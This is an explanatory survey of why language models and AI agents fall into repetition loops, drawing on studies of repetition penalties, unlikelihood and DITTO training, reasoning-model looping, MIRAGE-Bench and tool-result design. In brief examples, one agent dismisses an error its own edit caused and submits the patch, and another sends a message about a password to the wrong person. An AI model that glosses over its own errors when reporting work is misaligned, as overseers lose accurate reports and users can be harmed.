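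A longer output limit exposed another failure. Lazaridis and colleagues gave the 31B model three difficult list prompts, let it reason before answering, and allowed up to 8,000 tokens. With the edit, 12 of 48 runs ended in detectable repetition, down from 26. But in 26 runs, up from 6, the model kept correcting itself until it ran out of tokens, so more runs failed overall. The edit reduced verbatim repetition but didn't give the model the facts it was missing.

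### Repetition penalties

A repetition penalty discourages repeats during decoding without changing the model. The standard version lowers the model's raw next-token score for every token that has already appeared, before the scores become probabilities. It divides positive scores by the penalty and multiplies negative ones by it. The adjustment doesn't depend on how many times a token has appeared.

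A repetition penalty divides the score of a token that has already appeared, even when repeating it would be correct. Suppose the right next token has appeared before and has a score of 10, while a wrong one has not appeared and has a score of 8.5. A penalty of 1.15 lowers the right token's score to 8.7, so it stays ahead. A penalty of 1.3 lowers it to 7.7, so the wrong token now scores higher.

Lazaridis and colleagues saw this kind of damage when they asked Gemma 4 E4B for a long program in Rust. With no penalty or a penalty of 1.15, all 30 attempts were sound. At 1.3, only 8 passed, and at least 20 contained invented or invalid code. In one, the model replaced `writeln!`, a standard command it had already used, with `writable!`, which does not exist. The model also garbled ordinary phrases, writing "I cannot help with thus" instead of "I cannot help with that". The 31B model wrote sound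 code at all three settings, so the damage depends on the model. A test with one programming prompt cannot establish a safe value.

A penalty can also change the form of a loop without ending it. On the difficult lists, a penalty of 1.15 reduced the unedited 31B model's runs with exact loops from 24 to 4 out of 48. But runs with collapsed lists or endless self-correction rose from 8 to 26, so the total number of failed runs barely changed. The penalty helped the 26B model more, reducing its failed runs from 34 to 19.

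A repetition penalty is probably a poor fit for agents. Agents have to reuse the same tool names, argument names and file paths in their calls, and the penalty makes all of these less likely. In a long history, most common tokens have already appeared at least once, so the penalty also lowers the scores of many tokens the agent would need for a different action.

### Training against repetition

Normal training rewards a model for giving the correct next token a high probability. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a loss for giving probability to unwanted tokens. In the token-level version, these are the tokens that have already appeared in the context, apart from the correct next one. For each unwanted token $c$, the added loss is

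$$-\log(1-P(c))$$

which grows as the model gives $c$ a higher probability. A sequence-level version applies the same idea to repeated passages in text that the model has generated. The token-level version has the same weakness as a repetition penalty, since it discourages the reuse of words whether or not the text needs them.

Xu and colleagues designed DITTO to target self-reinforcement more directly. They take a sentence from the training data, repeat it until it fills the model's input, and train the model to make each repeat less probable than the one before. If a token has probability $p_{n-1}$ in one repeat and $p_n$ in the next, the loss is

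$$-\log\left(1-\left|p_n-\lambda p_{n-1}\right|\right)$$

The training loss is lowest when $p_n$, a token's probability on the nth repeat, equals $\lambda p_{n-1}$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a token that starts at probability 0.4 should fall to 0.2 on the next repeat and 0.1 on the one after. Half of the training updates use ordinary text so that the model still repeats names and set phrases where it should.

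Xu and colleagues compared the methods on continuations of Wikipedia passages, using greedy decoding. MAUVE measures how closely the output resembles human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 14.5% | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, token level | 28.3% | 7.4% | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, token and sequence level | 7.6% | 0.05% | 0.48 |
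| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | |

The combined form of unlikelihood training removed the most repetition, but its continuations often had little to do with the preceding passage. DITTO left more repetition but produced more human-like text. It also changed the underlying behaviour. When the researchers again fed in repeated sentences, the sentences' probability still climbed in models trained with unlikelihood but dropped quickly in the DITTO model. DITTO's developers made this comparison and ran the competing methods themselves.

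Changing the decoding method helped more than any of this training. With nucleus sampling at $p = 0.9$, the standard model repeated 1.4% of four-word sequences and scored 0.94 on MAUVE. DITTO raised that score only to 0.96.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, offer one explanation for why several of these methods work. They found a strong correlation between repetition in a model's training data and in its output. Repetition fell considerably when they randomly blocked attention to repeated words during training. In their view, unlikelihood training and remedies aimed at self-reinforcement succeed because they penalise repetition in the training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, describe a related method, HAPAX, which excludes from the training objective any tokens that an induction head could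 predict.

Newer training methods can eliminate almost all detected loops, but the model does not always finish its answer. Lazaridis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to prefer a different token at the point where a loop would begin. On 400 test prompts, the number of loops fell from 181 to zero. But for 113 of the 181 prompts whose outputs had looped, the new output still ran to the token limit. The method produced far less training data for Gemma 4 E4B and brought no overall improvement on that model.

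### From sentences to tool calls

An agent's history contains a lot of text that the model can copy. If the agent has made a call twice and received the same result both times, its context contains two copies of the same passage, and two copies were enough to start copying in Pythia-1.4B. Calls are also short and formulaic, and once the model has written a tool's name, it can more easily reproduce the arguments that followed that name earlier. Self-reinforcement could therefore help explain why an agent keeps pressing Ctrl+V on a screen that never changes. It is an even better explanation for how a model can repeat one sentence within a single response, where nothing interrupts the text.

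The harness, however, inserts an observation between two tool calls. Xu and colleagues placed their copies back to back, so their results do not show how much self-reinforcement remains when other text separates the copies. They note that a model can stop repeating a sentence once random sampling makes its current sentence differ from the earlier ones. A new web page or error message might have a similar effect, while another "OK" would change very little. If copying were the main cause of loops, agents would loop most when their environment keeps returning the same text.

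Copying alone would not predict some of Chen and colleagues' results with Qwen3-8B. The model was less likely to reissue a call where it had been looping than where an earlier repeat had returned a different result. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made it loop slightly more often, although sampling sharply reduces repetition in prose. It also looped more when the harness summarised its history, even though a summary can remove the earlier copies from the context. Copying may still contribute, since the situations differed in other ways too.

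Token-level copying also explains little about semantic loops, in which an agent repeats a step in different words. For example, an agent might search for "Lyon train strike" and then for "rail strike in Lyon".

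## Why would a model prefer a step it has already taken to one that makes progress?

Another explanation for loops, besides copying, is that a model learns some of its options better than others. If it has learned an easy backward step well but the useful step badly, it can assign the highest probability to the backward step, even though the training data favoured the useful one.

Most of the evidence comes from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. These models often get stuck repeating themselves, and most of their providers recommend a fairly high temperature to prevent this. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines what causes the loops and whether a higher temperature removes the cause.

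### Loops on competition mathematics

Pipis and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Each model gave 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, with up to 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

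| Model | Responses that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The threshold is deliberately strict. A looser rule of 10 tokens repeated 10 times would raise QwQ-32B's rate from 4% to 49%. But when the researchers read responses that only the looser rule flagged, nearly all were harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression.

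The OpenThinker3 models were made by distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher", in this case QwQ-32B. A student that copied its teacher exactly would loop about as often as the teacher. But OpenThinker3-1.5B loops in 30% of its responses and QwQ-32B in 4%, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in what the student learned are a key cause of looping.

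Most of the models also looped more on harder problems, which supports the same explanation. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the hardest third with the easiest third. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of its responses to the easy ones. The two Phi-4 models instead looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", which looks more like a failure to stop than a failure to find the next step.

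### How a hard step loses to an easy one

Suppose a teacher model, at a certain point in its reasoning, takes the next useful step 70% of the time and restates an earlier step 30% of the time. A student model easily learns to restate, because restating looks much the same in every problem. The useful step depends on the problem, and the student may be unable to tell which of several plausible steps is right. Pipis and colleagues show that ordinary training then makes the student favour restating, an effect they call risk aversion.

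Their proposition describes the extreme case. There are $n$ equally common kinds of situation, and each has its own correct action $a_i$. The training data takes that action with probability $1-p$ and an easy action $a_0$, the same in every situation, with probability $p$. The learner cannot tell the situations apart, so it must use one set of probabilities for all of them. If it gives $a_0$ the probability $q_0$ and each $a_i$ the probability $q_i$, its average training loss is

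$$-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

and the loss is lowest when $q_0=p$ and every $q_i=(1-p)/n$. The easy action keeps its full probability, while the hard ones have to share theirs.

With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, the easy action gets a probability of 0.3 and each of the five candidates gets $0.7/5=0.14$. The five together have a probability of 0.7, but greedy decoding picks the most probable single action, so the agent goes back. Favoring one candidate would not help the learner during training. If it gave that candidate 0.66 and the other four 0.01 each, its loss would rise from 1.74 to 3.00, because the penalty would be large every time one of the four was correct.

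Suppose the model gives the easy action of going back a probability of $p$ and, unsure which of $n$ forward steps is right, splits the remaining $1-p$ evenly among them. Greedy decoding then chooses to go back once $n$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$. If the training data favor moving forward by 70 to 30, $p$ is 0.3 and the threshold is 2.33. With two candidate steps, each has a probability of 0.35 and the model still moves forward. With three, each has only 0.233, so the model goes back even though the training data favor progress.

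Going back then turns into a loop because the model returns to the same decision, where the same probabilities lead to the same choice. This explanation doesn't require a tendency to copy, and it allows the model to word each return differently, so it could also account for semantic loops.

### The star-graph experiment

To test whether a trained network behaves this way, Pipis and colleagues built a puzzle in which they knew exactly which steps make progress. In the harder version, a start node leads to a root, which branches into five separate paths of four steps each. The goal is at the end of one path. The model receives a list of all the connections between the randomly labeled nodes, along with the labels of the start and goal, and must write out a walk from start to goal.

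The only difficult choice is at the root, where the model must work out which of five neighbours leads to the goal. Every other node has a single way forward. The training walks step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding.

A transformer with about 85 million parameters, trained from scratch on two million such walks, often looped under greedy decoding, going from the start to the root, back to the start and to the root again. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, although picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. When the paths were only two steps long, the correct choice at the root was easier to learn, and the model solved nearly every puzzle without looping.

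Smaller networks also looped more. On short paths with a larger set of node labels, the 12-layer network still did not loop under greedy decoding, but a two-layer network went from the root back to the start an average of 10 times per walk, and a one-layer network 53 times. This was partly because the candidates shared probability, but the small networks also overestimated the jump back, giving it average probabilities of 0.36 and 0.53, compared with 0.3 in the training data.

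These figures come from a corrected version of the work. In the original graph experiments, an error left padding (the filler that makes sequences equally long) unmasked during training. After Taehyun Kim pointed this out, the researchers retrained the affected models. Some effects changed, including how much the models overestimated the jump back, but the main conclusions held. The AIME results were unaffected.

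A real model's response shows a similar pattern, though less cleanly. One AIME problem pairs up the letters A to L at random and sorts the pairs into a list of two-letter words. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating, at first in varying words and eventually verbatim, that the letters of each pair are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations from this student model and 50 from its teacher at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a key insight in one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. This suggests the student gave useful steps much less probability than the teacher did, but nobody has listed the student's possible next steps at that point or measured the probability of each.

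### Making the same mistake at every visit

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, each training walk takes one of the five paths at random, follows it to the end and returns to the start if the path was wrong. An ideal model would give each path a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the start. The trained model came close, but its small errors were correlated over time, so a path given slightly more than 0.2 at one visit tended to get more than 0.2 at the next.

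Greedy decoding always picks the most probable step, so even a slight preference for a repeated step makes the model take it every time. In greedy walks, the model visited its most-visited path 11.8 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of tests. With sampling, the number of visits fell to about 2 and the success rate rose to about 99%.

The researchers compared the model's predictions at consecutive visits to the root. The most probable option was the same in 80% of cases, and the second most probable in 60%. Copying its own earlier choice cannot fully explain this, because greedy decoding never takes the second option, so the walk does not contain that choice for the model to copy. The correlation must come at least partly from what the network has learned.

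A small change to the training walks removed these loops. After the first choice at the root, the change lowered the probability of each path already tried by 0.1 and divided that amount among the untried paths. After one failed attempt, the tried path has a probability of 0.1 and each of the others has 0.225, a gap too wide for small learning errors to reverse. The model trained on these walks never revisited a path under greedy decoding and reached the goal every time.

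Hardness and correlated errors can also combine to make a failed option look better than an untried one. Pipis and colleagues built a graph with ten paths, in which the training walks take the correct path with probability 0.5 and four of the nine wrong paths with probability 0.125 each. Suppose the model cannot tell the paths apart until it has tried one. Once it has followed a wrong path, it can identify that path from the history as one of the four and assign it a probability of 0.125. The other nine paths share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so greedy decoding returns to the path that has just failed. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation for their results under greedy decoding, where the model took its most-visited path 16.9 times on average and succeeded in 15% of tests.

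OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved similarly on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made an error, derived a contradiction, started again and made the same error several more times. The researchers sampled 50 continuations each from this model and its teacher, starting at the first contradiction, at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 19 of the student's continuations and all 50 of the teacher's corrected the error.

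The student later got stuck in another loop while listing sets of three digits. All five of the teacher's greedy continuations from that point looped too. The text already contained several rounds of the student's circular reasoning. Such a history may keep a model looping when it would have escaped if it had taken over earlier, although the later position may also have been harder.

### How a few looping examples make a loop harder to leave

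Neither risk aversion nor correlated errors explains self-reinforcement, in which each repeat makes the next one more probable. In the basic star-graph model, the probability of jumping back from the root stayed near 0.3 or drifted down, no matter how many times the walk had already jumped back. Pipis and colleagues then replaced 0.1% of the training walks with ones that only alternated between start and root. After that, the probability of jumping back climbed towards 1 in most walks as the loop went on.

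Such a small share can matter because the model conditions on its own history. An ordinary training walk goes from start to root with probability 0.7 and back with probability 0.3, so it makes a given round trip with probability 0.21 and six in a row with probability $0.21^6$, or about 0.00009. Looping walks, which make up 0.1% of all walks, always make these round trips. After six of them, an ideal predictor would therefore put the odds at about 12 to 1 that it was continuing a looping walk rather than an ordinary one, and would assign another jump back a probability of about 0.94.

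At temperature 0.2, the added walks raised the average number of returns from 6.2 to 33.5 and cut the success rate from about 20% to 10%. The puzzle with correlated errors needed a larger share of looping walks to produce the effect. When 1% of its training walks looped, the average probability of the model's most likely path rose from 0.21 at the first visit to 0.80 at the tenth. Some pretraining text repeats many times, which could give real language models a similar bias.

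### Why a higher temperature shortens loops without curing their cause

At temperature $T$, the model raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Applied to the earlier example, with 0.3 for going back and 0.14 for each of five candidates, this gives:

| Temperature | Probability of going back | Average returns before moving forward |
|---|---|---|
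| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | Never moves forward |

With sampling, the chance of moving forward is the combined probability of the five candidates, so a high temperature ends the loop quickly. But sampling doesn't help the model identify the correct step, which still gets only a fifth of the forward moves at every temperature above 0 in the table.

In the star-graph experiments, walks at temperature 1 were still much longer than necessary. For this test, the researchers added some wrong turns to the training walks so that the model could learn to recover from a bad choice. Its walks averaged 67.4 nodes, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal within the token budget about 72% of the time. Similarly, high temperatures removed most loops on AIME, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer responses than their teacher.

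Sampling works much better against correlated errors because the learned probabilities are already nearly right. An ideal random search covers 30 nodes on average, in five attempts of six nodes each, and the trained model's walks averaged 29.6 nodes at temperature 1. A higher temperature can therefore be a good remedy when a loop results from a near-tie, but it is only a stopgap when the model hasn't learned what to do next.

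### Circular reasoning

Loops can also begin before any text visibly repeats. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, with 100 problems of each of seven types. Three types are calculations to hundreds of decimal places, using square roots, long division and Newton's method. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes. The paper distinguishes statement loops, which repeat sentences, from numerical loops, which repeat digits.

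Statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. At temperature 0.6, they appeared in 44.9% of responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but in no more than 3% of responses from any open base or instruction-tuned model. Reasoning models are trained on text that often backtracks and restates, which may make it easy for them to return to an earlier step, as the risk-aversion explanation requires.

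Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, but their measured rate may include correct answers. LoopBench counts more than 500 tokens of repeating digits as a loop. One sample problem asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros and could exceed that threshold.

Duan and colleagues report no significant relation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the AIME results. Splitting their figures by type of loop partly resolves the conflict.

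| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% |

Within each family, larger models produce fewer statement loops, as expected if weaker learning causes these loops. Numerical loops show no such trend. But the two families differ so much that size explains only a small part of the variation.

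Temperature also affected the two kinds of loop differently. When it was raised from 0.1 to 1.0, statement loops in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 61.4% to 3.9%, and numerical loops fell from 30.6% to 14.9%. In Phi-4-reasoning, however, numerical loops rose from 19.7% to 38.9%. The settings also differed in how many candidate tokens the model could draw from, so these changes cannot be attributed to temperature alone.

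To see when a statement loop begins, Duan and colleagues represented each sentence by the average of the model's internal activations and sorted the sentences of a response into 200 clusters. In the cases they show, the response was already cycling through the same few clusters before it began repeating sentences verbatim. They use this gap for a warning method based on a cumulative sum. However, some clusters seem to group sentences by tone. One contains both "This seems like a complex problem" and "Wait, but that's not helpful", so returning to it does not prove that the model has returned to the same idea.

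Duan and colleagues attribute a loop's persistence, once the wording repeats, to attention. The models they examined gave most of their attention to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. As repeated sentences fill the recent text, they attract even more attention, which raises the probability of repeating them again. The model's uncertainty about the next token drops almost to zero. This mechanism is plausible, but the researchers observed attention without altering it, so the increased attention could be a result of the loop rather than its cause.

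*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides stronger causal evidence, though for internal features rather than attention. Strengthening or weakening certain features changed how much a model repeated itself, but the same features were also active during harmless repetition. This complicates Duan and colleagues' claim that a loop is a distinct internal state, because their classifiers separated loops from normal reasoning, not from useful repetition. *LoopGuard* (2026) still describes why loops persist as less well understood than how to provoke them.

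### From reasoning to acting

These results apply directly to the reasoning that many agents do before each tool call. They apply less directly to loops across several tool calls, where observations interrupt the model's own text.

Risk aversion could still affect an agent's choice between calls. For example, a coding agent may be unable to tell which of five files contains a bug. Rereading the error log is reasonable in almost any debugging task, while the right edit depends on the particular bug. If the agent splits the probability of an edit among the five files, rereading the log could be the single most probable call even when the agent is more likely than not to edit something. Rereading it returns the same text, so the agent faces the same decision again.

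Chen and colleagues did not find a strong preference for the repeated step. At 250 points where Qwen3-8B had looped on CodeGym, they compared the probability of the looping call with that of the action that later broke the loop. The loop-breaking action was more probable at 49.6% of the points. This near-tie looks more like a case where small, correlated errors determine the choice than the example with five candidates, where going back was about twice as probable as any of them. When the researchers had the model choose one greedy action at each point, it repeated the looping call only 15.6% of the time. However, the probability comparison is biased towards the loop-breaking action, because it includes only actions that the model eventually took.

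Having an earlier call in context also seems to discourage an immediate repeat, which is the opposite of self-reinforcement. In another test on CodeGym, Qwen3-8B repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples when the record of that call was in its context, and in 48.8% when the researchers had deleted it. Like the star-graph model that learned to avoid paths it had tried, this model makes some use of its history, but unreliably. In about a quarter of its runs with summarised history, it repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context.

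A simpler decision task separates copying an action from preferring a familiar one. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models a record of past choices and results and had them choose between buttons with unknown average rewards. To test for copying, they filled the record with up to 100 repeats of one action. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, and became less certain of its choice as the repeats increased.

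The larger model instead settled early on the best button it had found, so with ten buttons and 50 turns, it tried only 65% of the buttons on average. Schmied and colleagues call this greediness. Like risk aversion, it leads the model to pass over untried options, but choosing a button that gives a good reward is still sensible, whereas repeating an action in a loop gains nothing. The result suggests that in larger models, copying may matter less but reluctance to explore may remain.

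Results on model size only partly fit the learning-error account. With summarised history, the loop rate on CodeGym fell from 57.3% for Qwen3-8B to 42.9% for Qwen3-14B and 38.5% for Qwen3-32B. With the full history, however, Qwen3-14B looped more often than Qwen3-8B.

Raising the temperature made Qwen3-8B loop slightly more often on CodeGym but much less often in Duan and colleagues' tests, which seems to contradict that account. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues count a run as looping after a single repeated call, while the studies of reasoning count only long repetition. Sampling can end a long loop early and still add occasional repeats to runs that would have had none. The star-graph model that never revisited a path under greedy decoding did revisit some with sampling, but it still reached the goal almost every time.

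## Why do agents retry an action that has just failed or changed nothing?

After each tool call, an agent has to work out from the observation whether the step brought the task closer to completion. Information that shows whether it did is called a progress signal. Many observations don't contain one, so retrying the same action can look as reasonable as any alternative. But agents also repeat actions after an observation that plainly shows failure, so a missing signal explains only some retries.

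### When the observation leaves the outcome open

Suppose a browsing agent clicks a button and gets back the same page. The click may have missed, the button may be disabled, or the site may be slow. Nothing on the page marks it as unchanged, so the agent has to compare it with the old one to find out. If it doesn't, it may carry on as if the click had worked. In one *MIRAGE-Bench* example, an agent tried to switch from a chat with Mike Chen to one with Mark Johnson. The click failed because its argument was malformed, and the agent then sent Mike the message about Mark's password.

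An error message shows that a call failed, but the right response depends on why it failed. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors by the action that should follow. After a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call. After the error "old_string must not be empty", it should correct the argument. After a refusal of access, it should stop and tell the user. A non-zero exit code with no message could result from any of the three, so an agent that repeats the call is guessing that the fault was temporary.

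An empty result is even more ambiguous. If a search for a customer returns `[]`, the database may hold no such customer, or the query may have timed out inside a tool that doesn't report its errors. The agent should report the absence in the first case and retry in the second. If it keeps rewording the query instead, it has entered a semantic loop.

A status of "not yet" is accurate and gives the agent a good reason to check again, but it does not show how long to wait or whether the job is still making progress.

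Some goals have no clear point of completion. A coding agent told to make a test pass can run the test, but an agent told to improve a summary has no similar way to check that it has finished. Any further draft might be better, which helps explain how a system can keep redrafting an answer after its meaning has stopped changing. Impossible goals cause a similar problem because an agent cannot easily establish that something is absent. One agent in *MIRAGE-Bench* had to fill in a form field called "Life community", which did not exist. After failing to find the field in a settings dialog, the agent scrolled down the page to look for it there.

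### Frozen loops in MIRAGE-Bench

*MIRAGE-Bench* tested whether agents recognise that they are repeating themselves by giving models inputs saved from the middle of a loop. To collect these inputs, it ran models including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B on all the tasks in WebArena and used string matching to find repeated actions. A manual check confirmed that the agent was issuing invalid actions and that the website was not at fault. The benchmark saved the agent's full input at the third repetition, and also at the sixth to cover more extreme cases. Each model under test received a saved input and wrote one next step at temperature 0.

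In one of these snapshots, an agent looking for an order dated 19 April 2023 has clicked element 1492, which does not exist, three times. Its stated reasons were to go to page 2 of the order history, then back to page 1, then to page 2 again. The agent apparently mistook each failed click for a successful one and so thought it was moving between pages.

Another model, o4-mini, scored each next step. It gave 0 points if the agent repeated the action without showing awareness of the repetition, 1 point if the agent did something else without mentioning the repetition, and 2 points if the agent acknowledged the repetition and tried to fix it, for example by noting that the link had done nothing and clicking element 1488.

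The published results give the share of responses that scored 0 and an average score between 0 and 1. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures, assuming that a 1-point response counts as 0.5 in the average.

| Model | Repeats the action | Changes it without mentioning the repetition | Acknowledges the repetition and changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% | 5% | 72% |
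| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2% | 11% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% | 10% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.0% | 11% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | 7% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 17% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.8% | 2% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 11% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.8% | 6% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.1% | 3% | 38% |

Most models repeated the action in about a third of the snapshots. When they changed course, they usually acknowledged the repetition first. A tenfold increase in size made little difference within the Qwen2.5 family. The table leaves out two DeepSeek models because some snapshots did not fit in their context windows.

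Differences of a few points mean little, since the judge agreed with human labels on only 75.6% of a 160-response sample drawn from all the benchmark's settings. Each snapshot begins after an agent, often one built on a different model, has repeated itself, and it ends after one step, so the percentages are not loop rates. A model that repeats the click once more might escape on the next turn. The models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

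### Noticing a failure and continuing anyway

None of the three descriptions used for scoring covers an agent that acknowledges the repetition and repeats the action anyway, as in "I have clicked this three times, so I'll try once more." The benchmark therefore measures how often agents continue, but not how many of them do so knowingly.

Its coding tasks contain a related failure. One agent ran a script to check its fix, and the script crashed with an index error that the agent's own edit had caused. The agent mentioned the error but decided it was unrelated and submitted the patch. In this case, dismissing the error led the agent to stop too early.

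*Feedback That Backfires* shows how a model can respond to an error message and still become more likely to repeat the failed action. The study compares a model's probability of writing a failed action when the history omits that action, includes it with a neutral acknowledgement, or includes it with the real error. On program repair, the real Python error made the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed program than the neutral acknowledgement did. But having the program in the history made them more likely to repeat it, with a median effect about 61 times as large. These models had at most 500 million parameters, so the ratio may not hold for larger ones.

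An observation that points out the repetition might help an agent that has not noticed it, but an agent that already has needs something else to try.

### Noisy observations in the lockbox study

In the mechanical puzzle that Zenkri and Brock used, agents repeated themselves even though the observations were exact. In the first experiments, OpenAI's o1 chose which of four joints a robot arm should move on a real puzzle, with a limit of 20 moves. It had 10 trials with each of three inputs: colour images, colour images with depth, and an exact list of joint positions. It solved 80% of trials with each input, but reached that level after 11 moves with plain colour images and 15 with the exact list. It misread the outcome of 21.7% of moves per trial with the images and 4.9% with the list.

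Ten trials are too few to show that misreadings helped, so the researchers tested the idea in a simulation with GPT-4o. The model read the joint positions as text, and the noise level was the probability that the text showed the opposite of what its last action had done. The researchers ran three batches of 10 trials at each of seven noise levels from 0% to 60%. GPT-4o solved 23.3% of trials without noise. Its success rate peaked at about two thirds with 40% noise, about 2.85 times the rate without noise, and fell at higher noise levels.

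Zenkri and Brock found a loop, meaning a repeated sequence of three or more actions, in about 80% of noise-free trials. Loops were about 26% less common at 40% noise. The researchers suggest that when a joint fails to move, the agent sees the same positions as before, so nothing prompts a different choice. A false report that the joint moved gives it something new. If so, these agents had an accurate progress signal, but their observations varied too little.

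The correlation of −0.69 between loops and success was reported without a confidence interval or p-value. The experiment is good evidence that noise raised GPT-4o's success rate on this puzzle, but weaker evidence that fewer loops were the reason. Noise could also have helped by making the agent return to a joint it had wrongly ruled out.

Success could also reduce the number of loops. If a trial ends once the agent solves the puzzle, a successful agent has fewer moves in which to repeat a sequence. Four joints allow only 64 three-action sequences. By a rough calculation, an agent that picked joints at random would repeat a sequence in about three quarters of 20-move trials, but in fewer than a fifth of 10-move trials. Failed trials would therefore contain more loops even if loops did no harm, and a rate of 80% may be little above chance when most trials run to the limit. Comparing only the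 first 10 moves of every trial that lasted that long would remove most of this problem.

### Building the signal into the result

The code that runs a tool often leaves available information out of the observation. For example, it may detect that a query timed out but still return an empty list. The results below are invented, but each replacement uses information that a tool could plausibly obtain.

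| Result that leaves the outcome open | Result with a progress signal |
|---|---|
| The same page again | `click failed: no element 1492 on this page` |
| `exit code 1` | `failed: config.yaml not found; set its path with --config` |
| `[]` | `status: ok, matches: 0` or `status: error, cause: timeout` |
| `in_progress` | `in_progress: stage 4 of 6, last output 3 s ago` |
| `draft saved` | `draft saved: 2 of 5 required points missing` |

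The two replacements for `[]` are typed results, which store a call's status separately from its data, so an agent can tell a search that found nothing from one that failed. Common tool protocols already let a tool mark a result as an error, but the mark does not give the cause. Woo and colleagues cite an audit of tool servers in which typed fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never included a cause or a repair.

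A good error message also indicates whether a retry is safe. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and repeating the call could charge the customer twice. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend advising a retry only for calls that read data, that are known to be harmless when repeated, or that the system protects against duplication. For other calls, the agent should first find out what the earlier attempt did.

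When a goal has no natural test, the developer has to supply one, such as a list of required points or a limit on the number of drafts. A list gives the agent something to complete, while a limit stops the work whether or not it is good enough.

### Moving the wait inside the tool

Zuplo, which makes API management software, found a polling loop in its product's assistant. The assistant edits project files and then checks that the project still builds. Each call to its checking tool read the build status once and returned `in_progress`, `success` or `failed`. The model called the tool repeatedly because it was following an instruction in its system prompt to keep calling until the build finished.

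Each poll required a full model call and usually showed only that nothing had changed. The polls also pushed useful material out of the assistant's history. The assistant kept a file's contents for 10 steps, and a single cycle of saving, checking and fixing could take eight or nine, mostly polls. The model could therefore lose the contents of the file it was editing, and losing history is itself a cause of repetition.

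Zuplo moved the repeated checking into the tool's code. A single call now checks the status every 5 seconds until the build finishes or 90 seconds pass. The trace below shows both designs handling an invented 40-second build, assuming the old assistant checked once every 5 seconds.

| Time since the first check | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Model calls the tool and gets `in_progress` | Model calls the tool, which starts checking |
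| 5–35 s | Model calls it seven more times and gets `in_progress` each time | Tool keeps checking, with no model calls |
| 40 s | Model calls it again and gets `success` | Tool returns `success` |
| Total | Nine calls by the model | One call by the model |

The seven calls in the middle of the old trace are all looping actions under the exact rule, and the new trace contains none. A 200-second build would take three calls with the new design. The first two would each return `in_progress` at the 90-second limit, and the second would count as a looping action.

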